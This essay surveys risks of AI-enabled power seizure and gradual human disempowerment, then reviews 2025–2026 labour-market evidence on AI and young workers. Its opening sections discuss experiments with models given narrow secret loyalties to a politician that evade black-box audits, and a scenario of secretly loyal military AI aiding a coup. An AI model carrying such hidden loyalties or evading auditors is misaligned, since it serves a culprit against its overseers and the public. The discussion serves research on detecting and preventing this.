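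The experiments in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* used small models that favoured one politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behaved normally. Auditors found them hard to distinguish from ordinary models. Knowing whose interests to look for helped, but detection remained poor. Checking the training data also helped. This agrees with an earlier experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which teams that could examine a model's training data found its hidden objective and a team that could only question the model did not. Outside inspectors therefore need much more access than an ordinary user has.

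These models were much simpler than a coup would require. Davidson and colleagues reserve the term "secret loyalty" for a system that pursues someone's interests flexibly and reliably in new situations, as a human agent would. A model that behaves oddly in a few prearranged circumstances falls well short of that. The experiments are good evidence that black-box audits are weak, but much weaker evidence that anyone could secretly control an army.

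*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that secret loyalties are easier to guard against than harmful aims that a system acquires by accident. A secret loyalty has a culprit, whom investigators can identify and remove. The list of likely beneficiaries is short, with perhaps 25 high-priority people and up to 2,000 more if it includes every insider with the necessary access. A single culprit is also unlikely to have compromised every developer, so a government could have AI systems from several companies check one another's work.

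The essay expresses little confidence that developers do the monitoring this would take. Monitoring is also difficult when the culprits are the leaders of AI companies, the essay's main concern, because a chief executive may control the records that would expose the plot and decide how much the auditors see.

### Who would have to act

Davidson and colleagues direct most of their recommendations at AI developers. They want companies to train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties or bypass security. They recommend letting independent auditors examine each model's internal workings, training data and code. They also want security measures that restrain even the most senior executives, and they think developers should tell outsiders what their unreleased models can do and who is using them.

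Governments could make these measures a condition of their contracts or put them into law. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want legislators from all main parties to receive information about the most capable systems, and government AI not to serve partisan interests. They advise against merging the leading developers into one national project unless other dangers make it necessary. Researchers and campaigners outside both groups could draft rules, improve methods of detection and persuade people that the risk is real.

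Davidson and colleagues admit that a strong leader might remove many of these safeguards before seizing power, but they give several reasons to adopt them anyway. A government cannot change the terms of a contract on its own. Other powerful people would resist losing information or authority. Many leaders might never plan a coup but would take an easy opportunity for one, so it helps to prevent such opportunities.

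Their last reason is that nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people should want protection against everyone else. This argument was more convincing when the leading developers and governments were further from having such systems. A leader who expects to be first has less to gain from mutual protection, and may decide that the best defence against a rival's coup is to put trusted allies in charge of the technology. In the 2017 quarrel among OpenAI's founders, each side similarly feared what someone else might do with control.

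### Amodei's ranking of possible culprits

On 26 January 2026 Amodei published a long essay about the dangers of AI, and one part of it concerned the seizure of power. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, was most worried about four uses of AI: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. He ranked the actors who might misuse them by their access to AI, their political power and their history of repression:

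1. the Chinese Communist Party, which combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state
2. democracies with advanced AI, whose safeguards could fail because AI tools need so few people to operate them
3. other undemocratic countries with large data centres, which they could seize from the companies that run them
4. AI companies, including his own

Amodei put companies last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or very suspicious. But he thought they could use their products to influence enormous numbers of customers, and wrote that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". Davidson and colleagues worried much more about company leaders, partly because they were asking who could overthrow a government. The Chinese Communist Party, first on Amodei's list, already rules China and does not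 need a coup there, so his concern was mostly that it could make its rule permanent or extend it abroad.

Amodei wanted democracies to deny China advanced chips and to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He considered mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home completely unacceptable. He found autonomous weapons a harder case because they could also defend a democracy, but he mainly feared that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

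Critics objected to both the ranking and the person who made it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that autocracy describes how a state treats its own people, while other countries should ask whether it is aggressive abroad. Amodei himself had written that the Chinese people were the most likely victims of their government's AI. This is a good objection to treating autocracy as proof of a foreign threat. It also applies to democracies, since any state with a decisive strategic advantage could dominate others.

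The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that some critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to check his argument, especially his call to keep chips from Chinese rivals, but it doesn't settle whether he is right. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found Amodei's remedies more worthwhile than his warnings.

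Later in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warned of a "surprise seizure of power" and made more specific proposals. It said that autonomous weapons should be subject to courts and legislation as well as to commanders, perhaps with a legal panel that could switch them off, and that governments should not use them at home. It also said that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have AI advice as good as the government's. However, it proposed that the government should be able to block a model only for four listed dangers. Like those in the draft bill, these do not clearly include an obedient model that helps its owner take power.

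### Rival developers

If several companies have similar systems, none has exclusive access, and each can help expose the others. Davidson and colleagues agree that rivals reduce the risk considerably, but they still see a serious risk from executives and officials who exploit their positions. Competition offers the least protection against a head of state. A president who wanted obedient systems could buy them from any willing company, and a company that refused might lose the contract.

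The protection also lasts only as long as the rivals stay closely matched. According to the LessWrong essay on secret loyalties, it is more likely than not that one company will eventually pull ahead of the rest. Amodei adds that even a lasting balance between countries might leave each government free to repress its own people, since a population without powerful AI could not use that rivalry to defend itself.

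### Slow armies

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that armies will soon replace their soldiers. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight kinds of barrier, including technical problems, bureaucracy and a shortage of factories. The Army, for example, took twelve years to replace its fitness test. In Ukraine, AI navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, but every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot. Small drones can't carry the computers needed to run the best models, and smoke, decoys and bad weather cause errors in the models they can run.

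Software has spread faster. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that image-recognition software raised the number of targets the US military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. People still take part in these decisions, but if each analyst handles many more targets, fewer analysts are in a position to object.

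Political pressure could also speed up adoption. According to the Brennan Center, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, called the purchase of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow" and ordered changes to put the military on a wartime footing. Steckler expects a major war with a country such as China to lower most of the barriers, although factories and new training would still take time. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to skip safeguards in such a crisis. Slow adoption is therefore a strong argument against a robot coup in the next few years if there is peace, but a much weaker one if there is a long war.

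A plotter would not need to automate the whole army either. Davidson told AXRP that it might be enough if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A rule that machines should stay out of political disputes could therefore help a plotter, even though it sounds like a sensible precaution. Human soldiers would also have to stand aside, and in a mature democracy they might not.

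### Courts and public resistance

People can also undo a coup. Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular that it handed power back. The soldiers were part of Ghanaian society and could not run the country without its cooperation. But he argued that sufficiently capable AI could replace the people who refuse to cooperate. That would require automation far beyond the army, so for some time a new regime could hold the capital but be unable to keep hospitals, power stations and ports working.

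Courts are in a weaker position because they rely on others to enforce their judgments and because they are slow. Davidson and colleagues point out that competition cases against large companies often take years, during which a company with rapidly improving AI could become much more powerful. Judges and legislators have a better chance before the machines are in place, when they can still decide whom the machines must obey, but that is also when they will find the danger hardest to believe.

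### Sharing AI without arming everyone

Some of the remedies could create another danger. If the way to prevent exclusive access is to give more people powerful AI, terrorists and hostile states may get it too, which is the danger Joy described in 2000. Davidson and colleagues answer that different abilities call for different treatment:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategic advice | Usually the public |
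| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, under supervision |
| AI research | A developer's employees and its auditors |
| Weapons design | Only a restricted group, with several government bodies overseeing it |

Giving a few dozen people from different institutions access may be enough to prevent one person from having sole control. That would limit the conflict between sharing access and keeping a system secure, but wouldn't remove it, because each additional person with access to a dangerous system could leak it, and every organisation that can inspect a model gives spies another target. Withholding a system from everyone would avoid these risks, but Davidson and colleagues warn that the safeguards would have to be impossible to bypass, because the first person to bypass them would have the system to themselves.

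A single national project might keep foreign spies out more effectively and end a reckless race between companies. It would also give one director and one president the position that Reeves holds in the 2030 scenario. The choice depends on whether theft or misuse from within is the greater threat, and Davidson and colleagues do not claim to have settled which is. They ask that legislators and courts oversee any such project, that it sell access to its systems through several companies, and that a legislature approve the appointment or dismissal of its leaders.

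## 2025 to 2026: the argument that people lose power gradually

In early 2025 several writers argued that people could lose their influence without anyone planning it, unlike in a coup, because companies and governments would come to need them less and less. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the process and gave the broadest account of it. They consider people disempowered once they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence events. They think this could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

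### Why institutions have served people

Shops sell what people want, most governments build schools and roads, and most customs do their followers some good. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think the main reason is that the economy, culture and the state have never been able to run without people.

Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of its income for more than a century. If AI does the work, less money reaches people as wages, and businesses serve whoever has the money instead. At first people may still grow richer while making a smaller share of economic decisions. Later, as Moravec had warned, businesses run by AI could outbid people for land and energy.

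Culture has depended on people to believe ideas and pass them on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas, so an idea could eventually spread without benefiting any human. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data for later models, and some of those models adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that ideas could spread without benefiting people.

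The state has needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Officials also use their judgement to soften rigid laws. If AI drafted the laws, applied them and explained them to politicians, citizens might still vote and politicians might still sign bills, but neither group would understand much of what it was approving.

People could lose power this way without anyone intending it. A company whose managers check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. A government may hand more of its defence over to AI because a rival has done so. Young people may not learn skills that they expect machines to have soon, which would give employers more reason to buy the machines.

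### A state that no longer lives on wages

Taxation is the easiest part of the argument to quantify. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, and keeps those rates as AI takes over more work.

| | Today | Partly automated | Almost fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 105 | 270 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 13.5 | 9 |
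| Tax on income from capital | 6 | 15.75 | 40.5 |
| Workers' share of tax revenue | 75% | 46% | 18% |

The government ends up with twice as much revenue, so it could make everyone better off. But if half the workers went on strike for a year, it would lose 38% of its revenue today and only 9% in the last column, not counting revenue lost from idle machines. Similarly, a school programme that costs 1.5 and raises wages by a tenth would pay for itself today by bringing in 1.8 in extra tax, but would bring in only 0.9 in the last column. The government might still run the programme at a loss because voters wanted it.

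Voters could ask the government to tax AI companies more heavily and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the problem from the economy to the state. People whose taxes used to support the state would depend on it for income, which would give it leverage over them. The companies would supply most of the state's revenue, so they could ask for favourable laws in return, spend some of the resulting profits on lobbying and advertising, and ask for more. A loss of economic power could therefore lead to a loss of political and cultural power, which would make the economic loss harder to reverse.

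Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. But governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11%. People can use one institution to correct another as long as they still have influence over at least one of them.

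### Three accounts of who ends up in control

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect control to go to the states and companies that own the AI. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly. They argue that once AI brings in the money, states and companies no longer earn a return on schools, salaries and welfare. Laine had already argued in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that the problem goes beyond inequality between rich and poor. Outsiders could no longer rise through talent, so whoever was powerful when AGI arrived might stay powerful.

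In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) expects a narrow human elite to hold power. He describes leading AI companies merging with the security services and buying up energy, logistics and other industries. Feudal lords needed stewards, blacksmiths and peasants, and owed them protection in return, but an owner of capable robots would need none of them. In his example, a family converts its car factory to make robots, which then cook, clean and grow food on the family's land. The government has nothing to tax because the family sells nothing.

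Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which nobody might be in control, as in Kaczynski's scenario, where people leave more and more decisions to machines. Institutions would pursue growth or their own survival. Each AI system might do exactly what its user asked while the economy as a whole moved further from what people wanted.

The three accounts imply different remedies. Giving everyone access to capable AI would help against control by a small group of owners, but it might speed up a competition that nobody controls. The accounts also differ about the state. Drago and Laine fear a rich state that no longer needs its citizens, whereas Carvalho fears that most states will be too poor to protect their citizens.

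Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but disastrous outcome. The self-sufficient family is its least plausible part. By his figures, one Taiwanese company makes 92% of the world's most advanced processors, using equipment that only one Dutch company produces. A family that wanted to replace its robots would have to trade with many people, at least until machines ran that entire supply chain.

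### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state relies on income such as oil revenue, so it depends little on taxing its citizens' work. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies supplied a share of revenue similar to oil's in those two countries, that would be a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

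Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Other minerals had a similar effect, but non-mineral commodities did not. He found at least limited support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can pay for stronger security forces, and their countries can grow rich without the social changes that usually encourage democracy. The last explanation fits AI poorly, because the countries that lead in AI have mostly been through those changes.

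Comparing countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark can mislead, because they differ in much besides oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in many cases from 1900 to 2006, to test whether they became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and in some tests resource wealth was associated with more democracy.

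Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the effect appears in the same data after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in many countries, and governments gained it only when they took over the industry. If that explanation is right, AI will create rentier states only where governments can collect the profits. Many may not be able to, because AI companies can record their profits in tax havens.

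In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) judged the evidence robust that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. That is a narrower claim than that oil destroys democracies. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America had on average been more democratic than their neighbours.

Norway is the best-known exception. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a free press, when it struck oil in the 1960s. It put its oil income into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion by early 2025, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway still needs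 its citizens to work, pay tax and serve in its army, so its example doesn't show that good institutions can survive without that need.

Autocracies differ from one another too. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single ruler had governed each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog (2023) attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which Oman's rulers had faced in a long rebellion. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but doubt that it offers much hope, because surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat.

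Oil money replaces only the taxes that a government needs from its people. Advanced AI might also replace soldiers and officials, so its effect could be stronger than any effect seen in the oil data. The oil data are therefore better evidence that existing dictatorships would become harder to remove than that established democracies would collapse.

### How people won the vote

If people keep their rights only while rulers need them, they should also have gained those rights because rulers needed them. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argue that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century to prevent revolution. Elites could have offered higher wages or poor relief instead, but they could have withdrawn these once the threat of revolution had passed. The vote was a more credible promise because it gave people the means to defend their gains later.

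Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) explain the British reforms without a revolutionary threat. Growing cities needed clean water and sewers, but politicians with small electorates won office by doing favours for a few voters. Many members of the elite gained from a larger electorate because it pushed politicians to provide things that benefited everyone. Adam Przeworski (2009) examined extensions of the vote around the world and concluded that poorer men won the vote mostly through the threat of unrest, while women won it mostly because parties expected to gain their support.

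England's Swing riots of 1830 suggest that even displaced workers can have influence. Farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places near the riots then elected more supporters of parliamentary reform, which helped to pass the Reform Act of 1832. The labourers had frightened property owners even though employers needed their work less than before. But the Act gave the vote mainly to the middle class, and most farm labourers did not get it until 1884.

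Military service seems to have helped as well. Drago and Laine describe research by MacInnes and colleagues (2024) on ancient weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power and wealth then became more evenly spread. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men over 19 who had served in the war. Yet it refused the vote to women under 30, many of whom had worked in munitions factories. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until the 1960s.

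Being needed can even make people less free. The economist Evsey Domar (1970) argued that landowners in eastern Europe forced peasants into serfdom because labour was scarce. So being needed has given people power mainly when they could also organise, refuse or rebel. Losing jobs alone might therefore do less damage than the argument for gradual disempowerment suggests, while automated police and armies might do more.

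### Votes, property and AI advisers

People who lost their jobs could still vote, and pensioners already get a great deal from governments without working. If most voters lost their jobs, they would also share an interest and could outvote everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while the real decisions were made elsewhere. This is plausible for a distant future in which nobody understands the laws, but much less convincing for the years before that, when voters could see their incomes falling and the government still relied on human judges, officials and soldiers.

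People would also keep their property if Hanson's comparison with retirement holds. But most people own few shares, and owners can lose influence even if nobody takes their wealth. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families nevertheless stayed rich for generations, which suggests that owners who fall behind may lose influence long before they stop living comfortably.

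A third objection is that well-designed AI could serve ordinary people. An honest AI adviser could explain a bill, warn its user about a manipulative campaign, or negotiate with the tax office. Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates of this kind, but they think reliable assistants would not be enough. A tenant with one loyal AI lawyer may still lose to a landlord who can pay for a thousand.

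Drago and Laine consider a related hope, that AI will help large groups of people agree on common action. They would welcome this but doubt that it will happen before AI replaces workers. Their doubt is reasonable, but AI assistants that can do office work can also explain and argue, so AI may become able to help people agree at about the same time as it becomes able to replace them at work. The objection that AI could help people keep power is strongest against the account in which nobody is in control, because millions of people with honest AI advisers would be likely to notice that they were losing power and could vote to stop it. The objection is weaker if a few owners decide what the advisers may do.

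The argument also seems to need almost complete automation. In the middle column of the table, wages have fallen to 30% of output, yet workers still supply nearly half of the revenue. A few essential workers may even gain leverage, as power engineers would if nobody could replace them. But a government that depended on 50,000 engineers could treat them very well and neglect everyone else, much as an oil state can look after the people who run its wells and its army.

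Carvalho thinks the change could also come faster than progress in AI alone would suggest. If a program improves from beating half of all programmers to beating 85%, fewer students will find it worth learning to code. The next generation of programmers will be weaker, and the same program might beat 95% of them. He suggests skills could collapse this way across the economy. This is speculation, and the game of Go offers evidence against it. As he notes, players studied the programs that had beaten them, changed how they played, and in 2023 one of them beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses.

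### Taxing AI and sharing its ownership

A government that relies on taxing wages will need another source of revenue if wages shrink. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2025) derived a formula for the most it could raise:

maximum tax on wages as a share of output = labour share / (1 + *ε* × labour share)

Here *ε* measures how much the amount of taxed work falls when the tax rises. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of output when workers receive 60% of income, and about 10% of output when they receive 10% of income.

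In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. AI companies already bill many customers by the token, so a 10% tax would add 10 cents to every dollar billed. The cloud company that runs the model would check the number of tokens and report the tax due. If it could not verify the number from outside, it would apply an average rate for that type of model or inspect the model itself. The money would go to the government of the country where people use the AI, which would help countries without AI companies of their own.

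Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else, so as not to discourage investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax on it, so the proposal is a way to raise money rather than protect jobs. It might also raise less than hoped, because people and companies can run open-weight models on their own machines without buying tokens. Carvalho adds that taxes on consumption raise little if most people have little income to spend.

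Shared ownership of capital would give people an income that does not depend on their work. The state can hold the shares, as Norway does, or individuals can. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that politicians could decide the amount. Shares that people hold themselves are harder for a government to withhold but easier to lose. Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies in 1992. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a few businessmen soon owned much of the country's industry.

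Drago and Laine want to keep people economically useful for as long as possible. They want developers to build tools that need a human user. Later, they want people to have their own AI systems, computing power and data, so that ownership is already widespread when most human work loses its value. They admit this is a temporary solution. Carvalho proposes to limit how much of the economy one person can control. Someone could use a chain of 51% stakes to control companies worth $300 billion while owning only about 30% of their value. He also wants to choose some legislators by lot, because they would have no campaigns for AI companies to fund.

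Irwin and colleagues argue that governments must tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Carvalho also argues for acting early, because people can agree on fair rules more easily while they don't know who will win. Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote supports both arguments, because it suggests that people can turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one only while they have it. Norway's experience also supports acting early, since its institutions were in place before it found oil.

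However, even if a law is passed early, a future government could repeal a token tax or stop a dividend if nobody could resist. By this reasoning, votes, independent courts and widely held shares are worth more than a promised income, because people can use them to defend everything else. A country that acts alone also takes a risk. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries give up part of the gains from AI to keep people in charge, the strongest economies may be those whose citizens have the least power. They conclude that such limits will mostly delay the loss of power unless countries agree on them, and that nobody yet has a convincing plan for what should follow.

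## 2025 to 2026: what the labour market shows so far

Gradual disempowerment begins with AI taking over paid work. In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said that AI could remove half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He also said that democracy "is premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value".

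According to Axios, employers might first stop creating new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace the remaining staff with AI. If that is right, slow hiring should appear well before high unemployment.

Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than once, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the other 10% and produce ten times as much. That would keep everyone in work only if customers wanted ten times as much. In June he said that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

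### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of a change comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a payroll company whose client firms together employ more than 26 million American workers. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and a revision a year later extended the data to June 2026. It follows the same firms from January 2021, which gives a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure. An occupation is AI-exposed if current AI can do or assist with many of its tasks.

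Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. The number in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15%.

Older workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable gap, whereas a general slump in, say, software would probably have hurt experienced programmers too. Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore found no sign of displacement across the economy.

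The gap comes from employers cutting back on hiring young people for exposed work. After 2022 young people became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of displaced workers would therefore miss most of the gap.

The effect on jobs may depend on whether AI does a task (automating use) or helps a person do it (helping use). Anthropic distinguishes the two in its records of how people use Claude. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automating use in an occupation. The association was much weaker among older workers. Helping use was not linked to job losses in this way, and among workers in their forties it was associated with slightly faster growth. One possible reason for the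 age difference is that language models are good at what textbooks and manuals contain, which is much of what a new graduate offers, and worse at what people learn on the job.

Base pay has hardly diverged between occupations more and less exposed to AI. However, the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs where exposure is high.

The gap may now be reaching workers in their late twenties. According to ADP Research, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds in July 2026 was 2.1% lower than a year before in highly exposed jobs and 1.8% higher in the least exposed jobs. Some of this would happen even if employers treated people in their late twenties as before, because people who weren't hired at 23 in 2023 are now 26.

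### Other explanations for the gap

In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot yet tell definitively whether AI is the cause. Education is the alternative explanation that most weakens their result. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points. In a second sample, it reduced the difference from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance.

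If the pandemic left recent graduates worse prepared, the smaller figures, which account for education, are closer to AI's real effect. But if graduates are struggling because AI can do what universities teach, accounting for education removes part of that effect. The pandemic cannot be the whole explanation, because among occupations where few people have degrees, the exposed ones also lost young workers relative to the unexposed ones.

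The timing raises another doubt. Exposed occupations boomed for young workers early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the boom. The other 17 need a different explanation. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, but adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them did not change the estimate. Remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners, explains little in the ADP data. But Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, found that it explains much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring.

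ADP's clients may also differ from other employers. They tend to be large, and following the same firms leaves out start-ups that might have hired some of these young people. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points, which could be chance, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, but show gaps in opposite directions in education, health and public administration. The evidence is fairly strong for banks, consultancies and software firms, but weak for the economy as a whole.

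### Slower job finding and lower graduate pay

Two studies from regional Federal Reserve banks support the finding that the problem lies in hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find work and not because they lose jobs faster.

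Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, asked how far workers in AI-exposed occupations could explain the general slowdown in people leaving unemployment. They grouped people by how firmly attached they were to the labour force and by whether their occupation was above or below the median for AI exposure. Between July 2023 and March 2026, the chance of leaving unemployment fell most for firmly attached workers in exposed occupations, but these workers are a small share of the unemployed and account for at most about a third of the overall decline. People in less exposed occupations account for roughly half. Something other than AI has therefore made it harder for most unemployed people to find work.

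Borovičková and Macaluso attribute the extra decline among exposed workers to AI because the two groups of firmly attached workers had moved together before 2023. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A similar gap opened briefly in the early 2000s. They attribute it to the spread of personal computers, but the dot-com crash also hit office workers in those years.

In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) gave each university subject an exposure score based on the jobs that earlier graduates in it had taken, then tracked new graduates wherever they ended up. Their results therefore include graduates who failed to enter an exposed occupation, who disappear from that occupation's figures in studies that sort people by occupation. According to the version that the Census Bureau published in September 2026, early employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates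 in the most exposed subjects, and their earnings fell by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

### Surveys that find little or no effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment among graduates in the summer of 2026. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They compared June, July and August with the same months of the previous four years, because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when a new class starts looking for work.

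Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among young graduates in 2026, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. They also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They mention that Altman had expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

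The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years both for young graduates, who often work in occupations exposed to AI, and for young people without degrees, who work in them much less often. The institute concludes that AI is probably not the main cause.

The Budget Lab at Yale looks at the whole workforce. Its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the mix of occupations should shift away from those most at risk. Their first report, in 2025, found broad stability. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's 14 October 2026 analysis still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment.

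Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, as similarly seeing no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" as of July 2026. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was about one vacancy for every unemployed person, and the employment rate of people in their prime working years was near its highest level in decades. Unemployment had not risen faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. McCrory noted that no occupation in the government's O*NET database has all of its tasks handled by Claude. That is good reason to doubt that AI has replaced whole occupations, but a firm can need fewer junior staff even when AI does only some of their tasks.

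McCrory's result conflicts with Kaymak's, and the two measured exposure differently. McCrory counted tasks that people automate with Claude, while Kaymak used what AI can do. By October Anthropic had also found tentative evidence of slower hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026).

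### How one change can look large or small

Many of these results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Suppose 1,000 graduates would all have become programmers on $80,000 a year, but employers now hire only 810. Of the other 190 graduates, 120 take jobs elsewhere at $50,000, 40 go back to university and 30 keep looking.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
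| Young programmers on payrolls | 1,000 | 810 | −19% |
| Graduates with any job | 1,000 | 930 | −7% |
| Average pay of those with jobs | $80,000 | $76,100 | −5% |
| Unemployment rate | 0% | 3.1% | +3.1 points |

A payroll study of programmers would find a large fall, and a study of graduates' careers would find lower employment and pay. A survey of unemployment would find a much smaller change, especially if it grouped these graduates with those trained as nurses or teachers. With only a few hundred young graduates in a monthly sample, the change could easily be too small to distinguish from chance. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden jump in graduate unemployment, but it does not rule out a moderate rise.

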